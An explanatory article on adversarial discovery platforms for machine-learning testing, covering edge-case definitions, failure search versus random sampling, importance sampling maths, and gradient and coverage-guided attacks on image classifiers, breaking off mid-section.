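# Adversarial discovery platforms for finding edge cases in machine-learning systems

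## What an edge case is and how a discovery platform works

An adversarial discovery platform is software that searches for inputs on which a machine-learning system fails. Developers usually check such a system by counting its mistakes on a test set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training. Test sets consist mostly of ordinary examples, since those are the easiest to collect, so a system can score very well on them and still fail on unusual inputs. To find these failures, a discovery platform generates candidate inputs, runs the system under test (the target) on them, evaluates the results and stores the failures. The part that produces the inputs is called the generator, and it can be an algorithm, a simulator, a person or another model.

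An adversarial input is one that someone chose or constructed to make a system fail. That person may be an attacker or one of the developer's own testers. Adversarial data is a collection of such inputs with correct labels or verdicts, for testing or training.

A road-sign classifier, for example, takes a camera image and returns a probability for each of several dozen signs. Its answer is the sign with the highest probability. A training program adjusted the classifier's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs matched the labels on a collection of photographs, without anyone writing rules about octagons or red borders.

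### Edge cases and corner cases

Engineers picture a machine's settings as a space with limits. A loudspeaker that distorts at full volume has a problem at an edge of that space, where one setting is extreme. If it distorts only at full volume, with the bass at maximum and in humid air, the problem is in a corner, where several extremes meet. *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, keeps this distinction. An edge case is a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario", and a corner case is a combination of such values. For the sign classifier, a very low sun would be an edge case, and a low sun behind a sign half covered in snow would be a corner case. BSI's first definition, from January 2020, also required the conditions to challenge the system's capabilities. The later definition omits this requirement, so a situation can be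 an edge case even if every system handles it.

Other sources use the terms more loosely. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) found no unified definition and covered both terms because they are so often used interchangeably. One definition it reports includes any "novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention". By that definition, electric scooters would have been an edge case when they first appeared, however many there were. The assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for developers to document their search for difficult inputs. These include data from the border between two classes and inputs so rare that a random sample is unlikely to contain them, such as a ball rolling onto the road behind a parked vehicle.

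Other definitions depend on the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case relative to the data that developers have collected, so an input stops being one once they add it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the vehicle-safety engineer Koopman similarly defines edge cases as things that the training data lacks or under-represents, even if they are common on the road. His team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman also counts any mistake by an automated vehicle as an edge case, except those caused by equipment defects. This seems too broad for testing, since it makes the claim that edge cases cause failures true by definition.

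A more useful working definition of an edge case is an input or situation that is rare in normal use and on which the system fails or is likely to fail. "Normal use" refers to the operating distribution, which is the set of inputs the target meets in use, with their frequencies. The failure rate is the probability that the target fails on an input drawn from that distribution. If *h*(*x*) is the classifier's label for image *x* and *c*(*x*) is the true label, the failure rate is Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*)]. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call one minus this rate correctness. They point out that it concerns future data, which is not yet available, so developers estimate it on a test set. If a snow-covered sign is missing from the test set, the estimate does not reflect whether the classifier fails on it.

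### Why a trained model has no list of boundaries

In ordinary software, a tester often knows where to look for failures. Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, give the example of a function that adds two integers. For each integer, the tester tries the two smallest allowed values, the two largest, and one from the middle. Combining the five values for each input gives 25 tests, which cover the places where such a function is most likely to break.

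The same recipe is useless for the sign classifier. Even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if each could take five values, the number of combinations to test would have more than 2,000 digits. Almost all of those images would be coloured noise. There is also no reason to expect the classifier's behaviour to change where a pixel reaches its maximum.

A classifier's decision boundaries are set by its weights, and a tester can find where they lie only by searching. A decision boundary is the set of inputs to which the classifier assigns equal probability for two or more classes. A handwritten digit that could be a 5 or a 6, for example, lies near one. Mimicry, a tool built by Weissl and colleagues, starts from an image and blends in visual features of the second most probable class until the two classes' probabilities are nearly equal.

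Inspecting a neural network's code is not enough to find its edge cases. Testers of ordinary programs measure code coverage, the share of lines their tests have executed, and then write tests for the rest. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the neural networks they examined, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. They proposed counting activated neurons instead, a measure they called neuron coverage.

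### Four things that share a name

A stop sign half hidden by snow is a rare natural input, which belongs to the operating distribution but lies far out in its tail. Koopman compares such events to lottery prizes, because a record of a million tickets will probably contain no million-dollar win even though such wins exist. He expects the distribution on the road to have a heavy tail, with huge numbers of different rare events that are each negligible alone but not together.

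An input can be outside the training distribution without being rare. If the developers photographed signs only on sunny days, images from rainy days will be unfamiliar to the system, even in cities where it rains most of the year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the extreme example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a fish. An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar things in a new way. Koopman describes a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop and then go in the first scene, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign.

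An attacker's alteration differs from both because someone intends the failure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples as inputs modified to change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose, while staying similar to the original. For example, an attacker might slightly alter a few hundred pixels in an image of a stop sign to make the model classify it as another sign. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, observe that such alterations rarely occur in the field unless the camera malfunctions, and consider them more relevant to security testing than to functional testing.

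"Edge case" can also mean any input that a tester's search finds, in which case the label describes only where the input came from. The same search may return a faded sign in fog, which is natural, rare and quite possibly outside the training data, and a pattern of pixel noise that no camera will ever produce. The platform stores both as failures. Much of the confusion about edge cases starts here, because the number of stored failures doesn't show how often any of them will occur.

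*Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, from the testing company Advai, classes failures as natural or adversarial by whether a human could have predicted them. Failures caused by fog, skew and rotation count as natural, while those caused by small unexpected variations count as adversarial. This division is useful for planning tests, but a failure that nobody predicted may still have a natural cause, such as a yellow raincoat. CSET notes that people cannot always intuit which inputs will look different to a model.

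### One cycle of a platform

A cycle starts with a requirement, such as that the sign classifier must return "stop" for every image in which a person would confidently recognise a stop sign. Falsification is the search for any one input that violates a stated requirement. Red teaming is the broader practice of testing a system by acting as someone who wants it to fail, and can start from something vaguer, such as a policy on forbidden outputs.

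The testers next choose starting inputs, called seeds. Suppose they take 500 photographs of stop signs that the classifier labels correctly. For chatbots and other generative systems, Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends writing a few dozen examples per category by hand, as close as possible to the inputs the product will receive, and then expanding the set with synthesis tools.

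The generator now makes 20 variants of each photograph. Riccio and Tonella distinguish three ways of doing this:

- It can change pixels directly, for instance by darkening the image or covering a patch. This is simple, but the results stay close to the seeds.
- It can use a generative model, a network that produces new images from a short list of numbers, and vary those numbers. The images can then differ a good deal from any photograph in the collection, though their quality depends on that of the generative model.
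- It can edit a structured description of the scene, such as a vector drawing of the sign, and turn it back into an image. This gives the tightest control, provided that somebody has built a good description of the domain.

The platform runs all 10,000 variants on the target and records each output. Suppose 1,200 get a label other than "stop". An oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is wrong, reviews them. (When the oracle is a language model, testers call it a judge.) The oracle must also check that each generated input is valid, meaning that it belongs to the target's domain, so that a person could confidently label it. If 300 of the 1,200 are too dark for anyone to see a sign, 900 failures remain.

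Many of these will be one photograph at slightly different levels of darkness. Platforms for ordinary software can use crash records to remove duplicates. According to its documentation, ClusterFuzz, which Google built for its Chrome browser, derives a signature from the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. A wrong label leaves no stack trace, so the testers have to choose a measure of similarity between images, and the number of distinct failures they count depends on that choice.

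The next step is to group the failures into failure modes. The failures in each mode share a cause or a describable pattern, such as "stop signs at dusk with headlight glare". In Google's guide for generative systems, human raters and automatic classifiers sort the outputs into failure modes and harms. For the sign classifier, a group is at first only a guess about the cause, which the testers can check by making new dusk images with and without glare.

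The platform then stores one or more members of each group as regression tests and runs them on every later version of the target. ClusterFuzz re-runs its stored cases once a day to confirm repairs, according to Google's *Fixing a bug*. Repairing a classifier usually means adding labelled images of the failure mode and retraining it. Retraining can shift any of the weights, so a classifier that has learned to handle glare may lose an earlier ability, which the regression tests are meant to catch. After the repair, the cycle starts over with the retrained classifier, which is effectively a new target.

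The figures from this example are also easy to misread. The attack success rate is the share of test goals or attempts on which the generator made the target fail. Here it is 9% counted by attempt (900 out of 10,000). If the 900 failures came from 150 of the 500 photographs, it is 30% counted by photograph. Neither number is the target's failure rate on the road, which depends on how often dusk and glare occur there.

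### White-box and black-box access

A generator with white-box access can read the target's internal values, so it can compute a gradient, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of "stop". It changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers this probability, then repeats both steps until the label flips. Pei and colleagues explain that training uses nearly the same calculation, except that it holds the image fixed and adjusts the weights. With black-box access, the generator can only submit inputs and read outputs, so it has to try variants and keep the promising ones.

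Sources define "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for anything between that and minimal knowledge. Weissl and colleagues call Mimicry a black-box tool because it uses no internal information from the classifier, although its image generator was trained on the same data as the classifier. The level of access also affects what a search finds. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) warns that adversarial data generated without regard to a model's structure often covers the model's possible behaviours poorly.

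### The oracle problem

The early tools that fed random input to programs needed no oracle beyond crashes and hangs, and they counted anything else as a pass. That oracle would miss the error when a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, because the classifier keeps running and returns its answer in the normal format. Riccio and Tonella note that such systems accept any input of the right dimensions, so the classifier will also return a road sign for a photograph of a cow.

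*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) formally defines a test input *x* as failing if the network's label differs from *O*(*x*), where *O* gives the correct label for every input. The difficulty is that nobody has *O*, since anyone who did wouldn't need to train a network to approximate it. People can label images by hand, but labelling everything a generator produces would be too expensive.

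So testers use substitutes, most commonly letting each variant inherit the label of its seed, on the assumption that the alteration was too small to change what the picture shows. Riccio and Tonella tested this assumption with five generators, three classification tasks and 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, but the inherited label was not always correct, and the checks matched the assessors' judgments only 78% of the time.

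Pei and colleagues avoided labels by running several networks trained for the same task and treating disagreement as a sign of error. For example, one driving network steered left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. A third substitute for labels is the metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should behave when inputs change. One such rule is that tilting the photograph by two degrees must not change the output from "stop".

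All of these produce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues rate false positives as rare in traditional software testing and prevalent in machine-learning testing, so a person needs to check at least a sample of the failures a platform counts.

### Origins

The cycle developed from fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random or malformed input until it breaks. The name comes from a 1988 class project under Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin, in which random input crashed between a quarter and a third of the UNIX utilities tested. Fuzzing has since become an industrial process. Google's *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (2019) reports that the tool had found more than 16,000 bugs in Chrome and automated the process from detecting a bug to closing its report. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the idea separately. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small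 to notice could fool image networks, and in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to compute such changes. Slides by Koopman (2018) reproduce two of the 2013 images, a car and a bus that the networks no longer recognised after changes that are visible only when magnified. DeepXplore combined the two approaches in 2017, using a coverage measure modelled on software testing and a gradient search like those used to create adversarial examples. Other work followed quickly, and 85% of the papers on machine-learning testing that Zhang and colleagues had collected by June 2019 had appeared since 2016.

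### The claim about adversarial data

The strongest claim for discovery platforms is that adversarial data is a principal source of edge cases. The reasoning is that searching for rare failures finds them sooner than waiting for them to occur. Google's guide comes close to this claim when it advises testers to select data that could elicit problematic output, to learn how a model behaves on out-of-distribution examples and edge cases.

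"Source" here may refer to how developers learn about edge cases or to what causes the failures. On the first reading, the claim is that developers learn of more edge cases, or more important ones, through deliberate search than through road tests, user complaints and accident reports. On the second, the claim is that a large share of failures in use happen because someone constructed the input. Comparing discovery methods on the same target would help test the first claim. Testing the second requires records of failures in deployed systems, with the cause of each one established.

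## The mathematics of searching for failures instead of sampling them

Most arguments for adversarial data start from the inefficiency of random sampling. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note that a random search for failures becomes slow, or even hopeless, when failures are rare. Their survey covers cars, aircraft and other machines in which software acts on the physical world. Engineers often do safety validation late in development, when the remaining failures can be extremely rare.

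Records of past use contain only what has already happened, which is the point of Koopman's comparison with lottery prizes. They also cover only the conditions that somebody was willing to operate in. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images. They generated the images in a flight simulator, so they could include approaches that might be too dangerous to fly.

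Security is a further reason to search for failures. An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random from the operating distribution, but keeps trying until something works. A spammer, for example, rewords a message until the filter lets it through. Optimisation can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a program adjusts the design of a part until a learned model predicts that it will be strong, it may well produce a part whose strength the model overestimates. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a model that makes errors on randomly corrupted images cannot be secure against someone who looks for the worst case.

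The arguments from rarity and from logs are about how developers learn about edge cases, while the security argument is about what causes failures in use. The security argument is much stronger for a spam filter than for a runway detector.

### The cost of waiting for a failure

Suppose a target fails on each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. It passes all of *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, 1,000 tests have only a 63% chance of revealing a failure. It takes about 3,000 tests to reach 95%.

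The same formula gives the value of a clean record. If a target has passed *n* tests without a failure, developers want to know which failure rates they can rule out. They set the probability of a clean record to 5%, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and take logarithms:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/*p* tests with no failures, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6/*p*.

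*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to automated cars. Traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Counting each mile as one test gives *p* = 0.0000000109, so the cars would have to drive 3/*p*, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Even 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, would take about 64 million miles. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence of whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

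Kalra and Paddock describe the 275 million miles as a lower bound, because it assumes that the cars cause no deaths during the test. A test plan that tolerates one death needs about 435 million. Measuring the fatality rate, instead of showing that it is below some limit, takes far longer. The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of failures observed. An estimate within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, these would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure, because deaths would be rarer.

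For injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, 3/*p* is only about 3.9 million miles. Test driving can therefore settle some safety questions, but it becomes difficult for questions about rare and severe events.

The calculation also understates the testing needed because it treats all miles as interchangeable. A million miles on the same sunny motorway are not a million independent tests of the operating distribution. The full 12.5 years of testing would also have to use a single version of the software, since a retrained system could have new failures.

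The number of tests required also depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, under which that number grows with 1/*p*² instead of 1/*p*. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, it requires about 1.8 million clean tests, compared with 3,000 for the exact calculation. A developer who reports how many tests a safety claim requires should therefore also report the formula.

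### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the probability of failure

Random tests take a lot of effort, which is a good reason to search for failures instead, but a search may not answer the question the random tests were meant to answer. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks. They write *x* for the disturbances a target meets, such as gusts of wind, a pedestrian's movements or sensor errors, and *p*(*x*) for their probability density in the operating environment.

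- Falsification looks for any *x* that makes the target violate its requirement.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*).
- Failure probability estimation computes the total probability of all failing *x*, which is the failure rate if *p*(*x*) describes actual use correctly.

The answers can differ widely even for a very simple target. Suppose the target's input is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target fails whenever the number is above 5. A falsification tool succeeds by returning 9, because any input above 5 is a failure. The most likely failures lie just above 5, where the density is more than a trillion times higher than at 9. Finding either kind of failure does not give the failure probability, which is about 2.9 in 10 million.

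Search is much faster than sampling here because it can use more information than pass or fail. Corso and colleagues describe cost functions, which measure how close a test came to failure. For collision avoidance, a common choice is the miss distance, the smallest gap between two vehicles during a simulated encounter. If one encounter ends with a gap of 400 metres and another with 30, the search continues from the second. In the one-number example, the cost function could be the distance to 5. A search that starts at 0, tries a step of 0.5 in each direction and keeps the better one finds a failure after 11 steps, or 22 tests. Random sampling would take 3.5 million tests on average.

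This advantage depends on the cost function falling steadily as the search approaches a failure. In complex systems, the function often has many local minima, points where every small change makes the target look safer even though a failure exists elsewhere. A failure region can also be so isolated that nearby cost values don't indicate it, and then a cost-guided search is no better than random testing.

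Developers can search for likely failures as well as extreme ones by adding the probability of the disturbances to the cost function. Adaptive stress testing, a method for simulated aircraft and vehicles, does this at every time step. The failure it finds is more useful to an engineer than an arbitrary one, but the probability of that failure isn't the system's failure rate, since thousands of slightly less likely failures may together be much more probable than the most likely one.

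These tasks are easy to confuse because their vocabulary overlaps. Moss and colleagues score falsification by the share of evaluations that end in failure, and note that some people call this share the failure rate. Like the attack success rate, it measures how well a search finds failures.

### Correcting for a biased search

Importance sampling lets testers estimate the failure probability while searching for failures. They deliberately oversample failures, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

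The failure probability *P* is the sum, or for continuous inputs the integral, of the density *p*(*x*) over all inputs that fail. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the target fails on *x* and 0 if it passes:

*P* = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

Now choose another distribution, the proposal *q*(*x*), which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the value unchanged:

*P* = ∫ *F*(*x*) [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*

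The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from *q*, where each failure has weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). For example, a failure that is a thousand times as likely under *q* as under *p* has a weight of one thousandth. The tester estimates this average by drawing *N* inputs from *q*, running the target on them, adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by *N*. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

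How much the estimate varies around the correct value depends on the proposal. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal proposal is the operating distribution restricted to the failures, *q*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) / *P*. Every draw would then be a failure with a weight of exactly *P*, so a single test would be enough. Nobody can construct this proposal, because that would require knowing *P* and exactly which inputs cause failures. But testers can approximate it by first searching for failures and then centring the proposal on those they find. The adversarial inputs from the search then help measure how often the system fails, which they cannot do alone.

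In the one-number example, *P* is about 2.9 in 10 million. With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 100 failures, which take about 350 million samples to find.

Now let the proposal be a normal distribution with the same width, centred on 5. About half of all draws fail. Dividing the two bell curves gives the weight:

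*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) = exp(12.5 − 5*x*)

A failure at 5 gets a weight of 3.7 in a million. A failure at 6 gets a weight about 150 times smaller, because the proposal draws such values far more often than the operating distribution does. The number of samples needed depends on the average squared weight, counting passes as zero, which is about 6.7*P*². Subtracting the squared mean, *P*², gives a variance of 5.7*P*² for a single draw. Averaging over *N* draws divides this by *N*, so a relative error of 10% requires 5.7/*N* = 0.01. That gives about 570 samples, roughly 1/600,000 of the number plain sampling needs for the same precision.

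### The missing half

The proposal worked because it was centred on the only failure region. Suppose the target also fails below −5. By symmetry, the true failure probability doubles to 5.7 in 10 million. The tester doesn't know about the second region and again draws 570 samples from the distribution centred on 5.

None of the samples will land below −5, which is ten standard deviations from the centre of the proposal. The tester again obtains an estimate of about 2.9 in 10 million with an apparent relative error of 10%, but this is half the true value. The samples are the same as they would be if the second region did not exist, so no calculation on them can reveal the mistake, including a check for unusually large weights, the warning sign that Corso and colleagues recommend.

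The estimate is still correct on average, because about once in 10²³ draws a sample lands below −5 and gets a weight of at least 2 × 10¹⁶, which offsets the low estimates from all the runs that missed the region. But a single run will almost certainly miss the region and give an estimate that is too low.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a theorem on the "perils of under-estimation" that covers a general version of this problem. The paper divides the failures into local regions, each with a dominating point, roughly the region's most probable point. A proposal that misses one of these points can have an arbitrarily large relative error even when its samples look normal. A follow-up paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), adds that if the missed point contributes much of the probability, the set of failures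 appears smaller than it is. The mistake therefore tends to make a target look safer than it is.

The same thing happens in experiments. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) simulated a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and it falls in about 2 out of 100,000 runs. One method they compared, a variant of the cross-entropy method, repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the samples that came closest to failing. It settled on falls in one direction, and over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only five percentage points.

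Plain sampling was also off in these trials, by 39% on average, but its estimates had a spread of 99 percentage points. A trial of 50,000 runs contains about one fall, so the result is clearly unreliable. The cross-entropy estimates agreed closely with one another but were wrong by half. The method proposed by Delecki and colleagues sampled both directions and was 4% too low, with a spread of six points. They checked these results against 10 million plain runs, which is feasible for a pendulum simulation. For a target that fails once in a billion runs, the same check would take billions of runs, and the developers would have no reference value for detecting the error.

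The only difficulty is finding both regions. Once the tester knows about them, they can easily correct the estimate by drawing half of the samples from a distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −5. About 570 samples again give a relative error of 10%, and this time the estimate is right.

Moss and colleagues therefore reserve part of their tests for exploration. Their program fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts where the target will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, it chooses three new inputs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one at the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. Early rounds favour inputs that are likely in operation, but this preference fades so that the program eventually covers unlikely areas too. On artificial problems with up to three separate failure regions, the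 program estimated the failure probability accurately with far fewer tests than plain sampling.

These problems, however, had only two input variables, as did the runway detector, for which the program varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. With two variables, the program can evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points, but with ten, an equally fine grid would have about 10²⁷ points. Delecki and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of variance, which in importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the proposal is very well designed.

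### Random noise and the nearest error

Images have far more than ten dimensions, yet searching for errors near a given image is often quick. Ford and colleagues explain why with a short geometric argument.

Take an image that the classifier labels correctly and add random noise to it, drawing a separate normal value with standard deviation σ for every colour value. Suppose that the images the classifier gets wrong all lie beyond a flat boundary, at a distance *d* from the original. Noise pushes the image in a random direction, but only the part of the push that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image is an error if this one variable exceeds *d*. If Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below *t*, the error rate μ under noise is:

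μ = Φ(−*d*/σ)

Solving for the distance gives:

*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the error rate is 1%, the nearest error lies about 2.3σ from the original image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.3. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each of which receives its own noise, so a typical noisy image lies about σ√150,528, or 388σ, from the original. That is almost 170 times as far as the nearest error. A person would see the noise at once but could easily overlook a change of 2.3σ spread over the whole image.

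Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly. If noise causes one error in a million instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error is 4.8σ away, so reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold roughly doubles the distance.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. For each test image, they determined how much noise produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient search to find the nearest error they could. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction, but the formula is only approximate for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When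 the search could target any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024.

The paper also uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. Among all sets of errors with the same error rate under noise, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, is furthest from the typical noisy image. The median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is therefore at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) for every classifier. But the theorem applies only to the noisy images. For clean images, the link between error rate and distance depends on the boundary being roughly flat, and there are exceptions. One classifier of handwritten digits had learned to resist small deliberate alterations but was 78% accurate under strong random noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier.

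This result supports the claim about adversarial data less than it may seem to. It explains why a search that follows the gradient can find an error very close to the original. But with a 1% error rate under noise, about 300 random noisy copies would have had a 95% chance of revealing a failure too. In the slices of image space that Ford and colleagues plotted, the error found by the search and an error from random noise often lay in the same connected region, so the search had found the nearest point of a weakness that random tests could also find. They recommend that researchers also measure errors under random corruptions, which is much easier than measuring the distance to the nearest error. The search has a real advantage when the error rate under noise is very small. At one in a million, the same chance of finding a failure would take about three million noisy copies.

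The link is also weaker for corruptions that do not resemble noise. Training on deliberate alterations made the CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate on noisy and blurred images, but reduced its accuracy from 77% to 44% on images with severe artificial fog and from 86% to 55% on images with severely altered contrast. For a road-sign classifier, fog is a more plausible edge case than independent noise in every pixel.

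### Failures that stay hidden and failures that never occur

An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence of safety than a random sample without failures. Three thousand random tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence. A search that finds nothing in the same number of steps gives no such bound, because it may have stayed in one small region of the input space or used a method that does not suit the target.

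Several published defences against adversarial examples left the classifier's errors in place but made its gradients vanish, so a gradient search had no direction to follow and stopped finding the errors. Ford and colleagues tested a number of these defences with random noise and found no improvement over an undefended classifier. Random tests therefore exposed a weakness in these classifiers that the gradient search had missed.

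Testers can measure a search's coverage to decide when to stop. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the input space that contains no test. A small dispersion means that no large area is untested, but the tests can still miss a failure region smaller than the ball, and dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions. Proving that no failure exists generally requires formal verification, which analyses a mathematical model of the target instead of running tests on it. Formal verification works for small neural networks but scales badly, so developers of networks with millions of weights usually have only black-box tests.

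Even a confirmed failure may never occur in use. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this on an artificial image task for which they knew the correct boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people would also find difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the search was restricted to the data manifold, the set of images that the task could actually produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult images near the boundary. On this task, most of the failures found by an unrestricted search therefore could not have occurred naturally, though an attacker could still use those inputs. It is unclear whether the same proportion holds for natural photographs, because nobody has an exact description of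 their manifold.

Importance sampling is supposed to deal with this by giving improbable failures a small weight, but the weights depend on *p*(*x*), which developers have to model from data or expert judgment. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles follow a normal distribution around three degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and noted that historical flight data could improve on this. Small errors in such assumptions can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare failure. If the input in the one-number example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 5 rises almost tenfold, from 2.9 to 27 in 10 million. If its distribution has a heavy tail, the difference can be much larger. Developers need logs to find out how often rare events happen, so the shortage of rare events in those logs is a problem for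 reweighting too.

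## Experiments on image and tabular classifiers

Importance sampling requires a probability for every input, and nobody knows these probabilities for photographs of road signs. Researchers who test image classifiers therefore mostly settle for falsification. They alter images that a classifier labels correctly until it makes a mistake, and count the mistakes.

Failures are easier to search for in image collections like these because the images are small, each has an agreed label, and a wrong answer hurts nobody. MNIST, the most common collection, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes, including animals and vehicles. Experiments on these collections can show how efficiently a method finds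 failures and how it compares with other methods, but not how often the failures would occur in use or how much harm they would do, because the collections contain no information about either.

### Gradient ascent within a small limit

The standard gradient search is the projected-gradient attack, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe as an optimisation problem. They write *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) for the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ does worse on an image *x* with the label *y*. The attack looks for an alteration δ of the image that raises the loss as far as possible:

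max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), for δ in *S*

*S* is the set of permitted alterations. It usually contains every alteration that changes no pixel by more than a small limit ε. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit, and repeats one update:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sgn(∇*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient ∇*L* at each pixel, so every pixel moves by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to the limit.

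For example, an image might have two pixels, both at 0.50, with a limit ε of 0.10 and a step size α of 0.04. If the gradient stays positive for the first pixel and negative for the second, the pixels are at 0.54 and 0.46 after one step, and at 0.58 and 0.42 after two. The third step would take them to 0.62 and 0.38, beyond the limit, so the projection sets them to 0.60 and 0.40. The attack succeeds if the label changes at any step. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, is a single step of this kind with α equal to ε.

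The loss has many local maxima, so one run could stop at a mild failure and miss a much worse one nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same test image, and repeated this for several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the runs ended at images about as far apart as random points within the perturbation limit. The researchers conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone will find much worse failures, but concede that isolated ones may exist.

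The small limit on pixel changes lets each altered image keep its seed's label, but it also excludes most natural edge cases from the search. For example, snow on a stop sign changes many pixels by far more than any such limit allows.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Pei and colleagues criticised gradient attacks for a different reason. In their measurements, adversarial images activated only about half of a network's neurons, so any faulty behaviour that depended on the other half stayed hidden. In their example, a network sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron may respond to noses and another to the colour red, but ordinary test photographs rarely activate both strongly, so testers would not discover that the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car.

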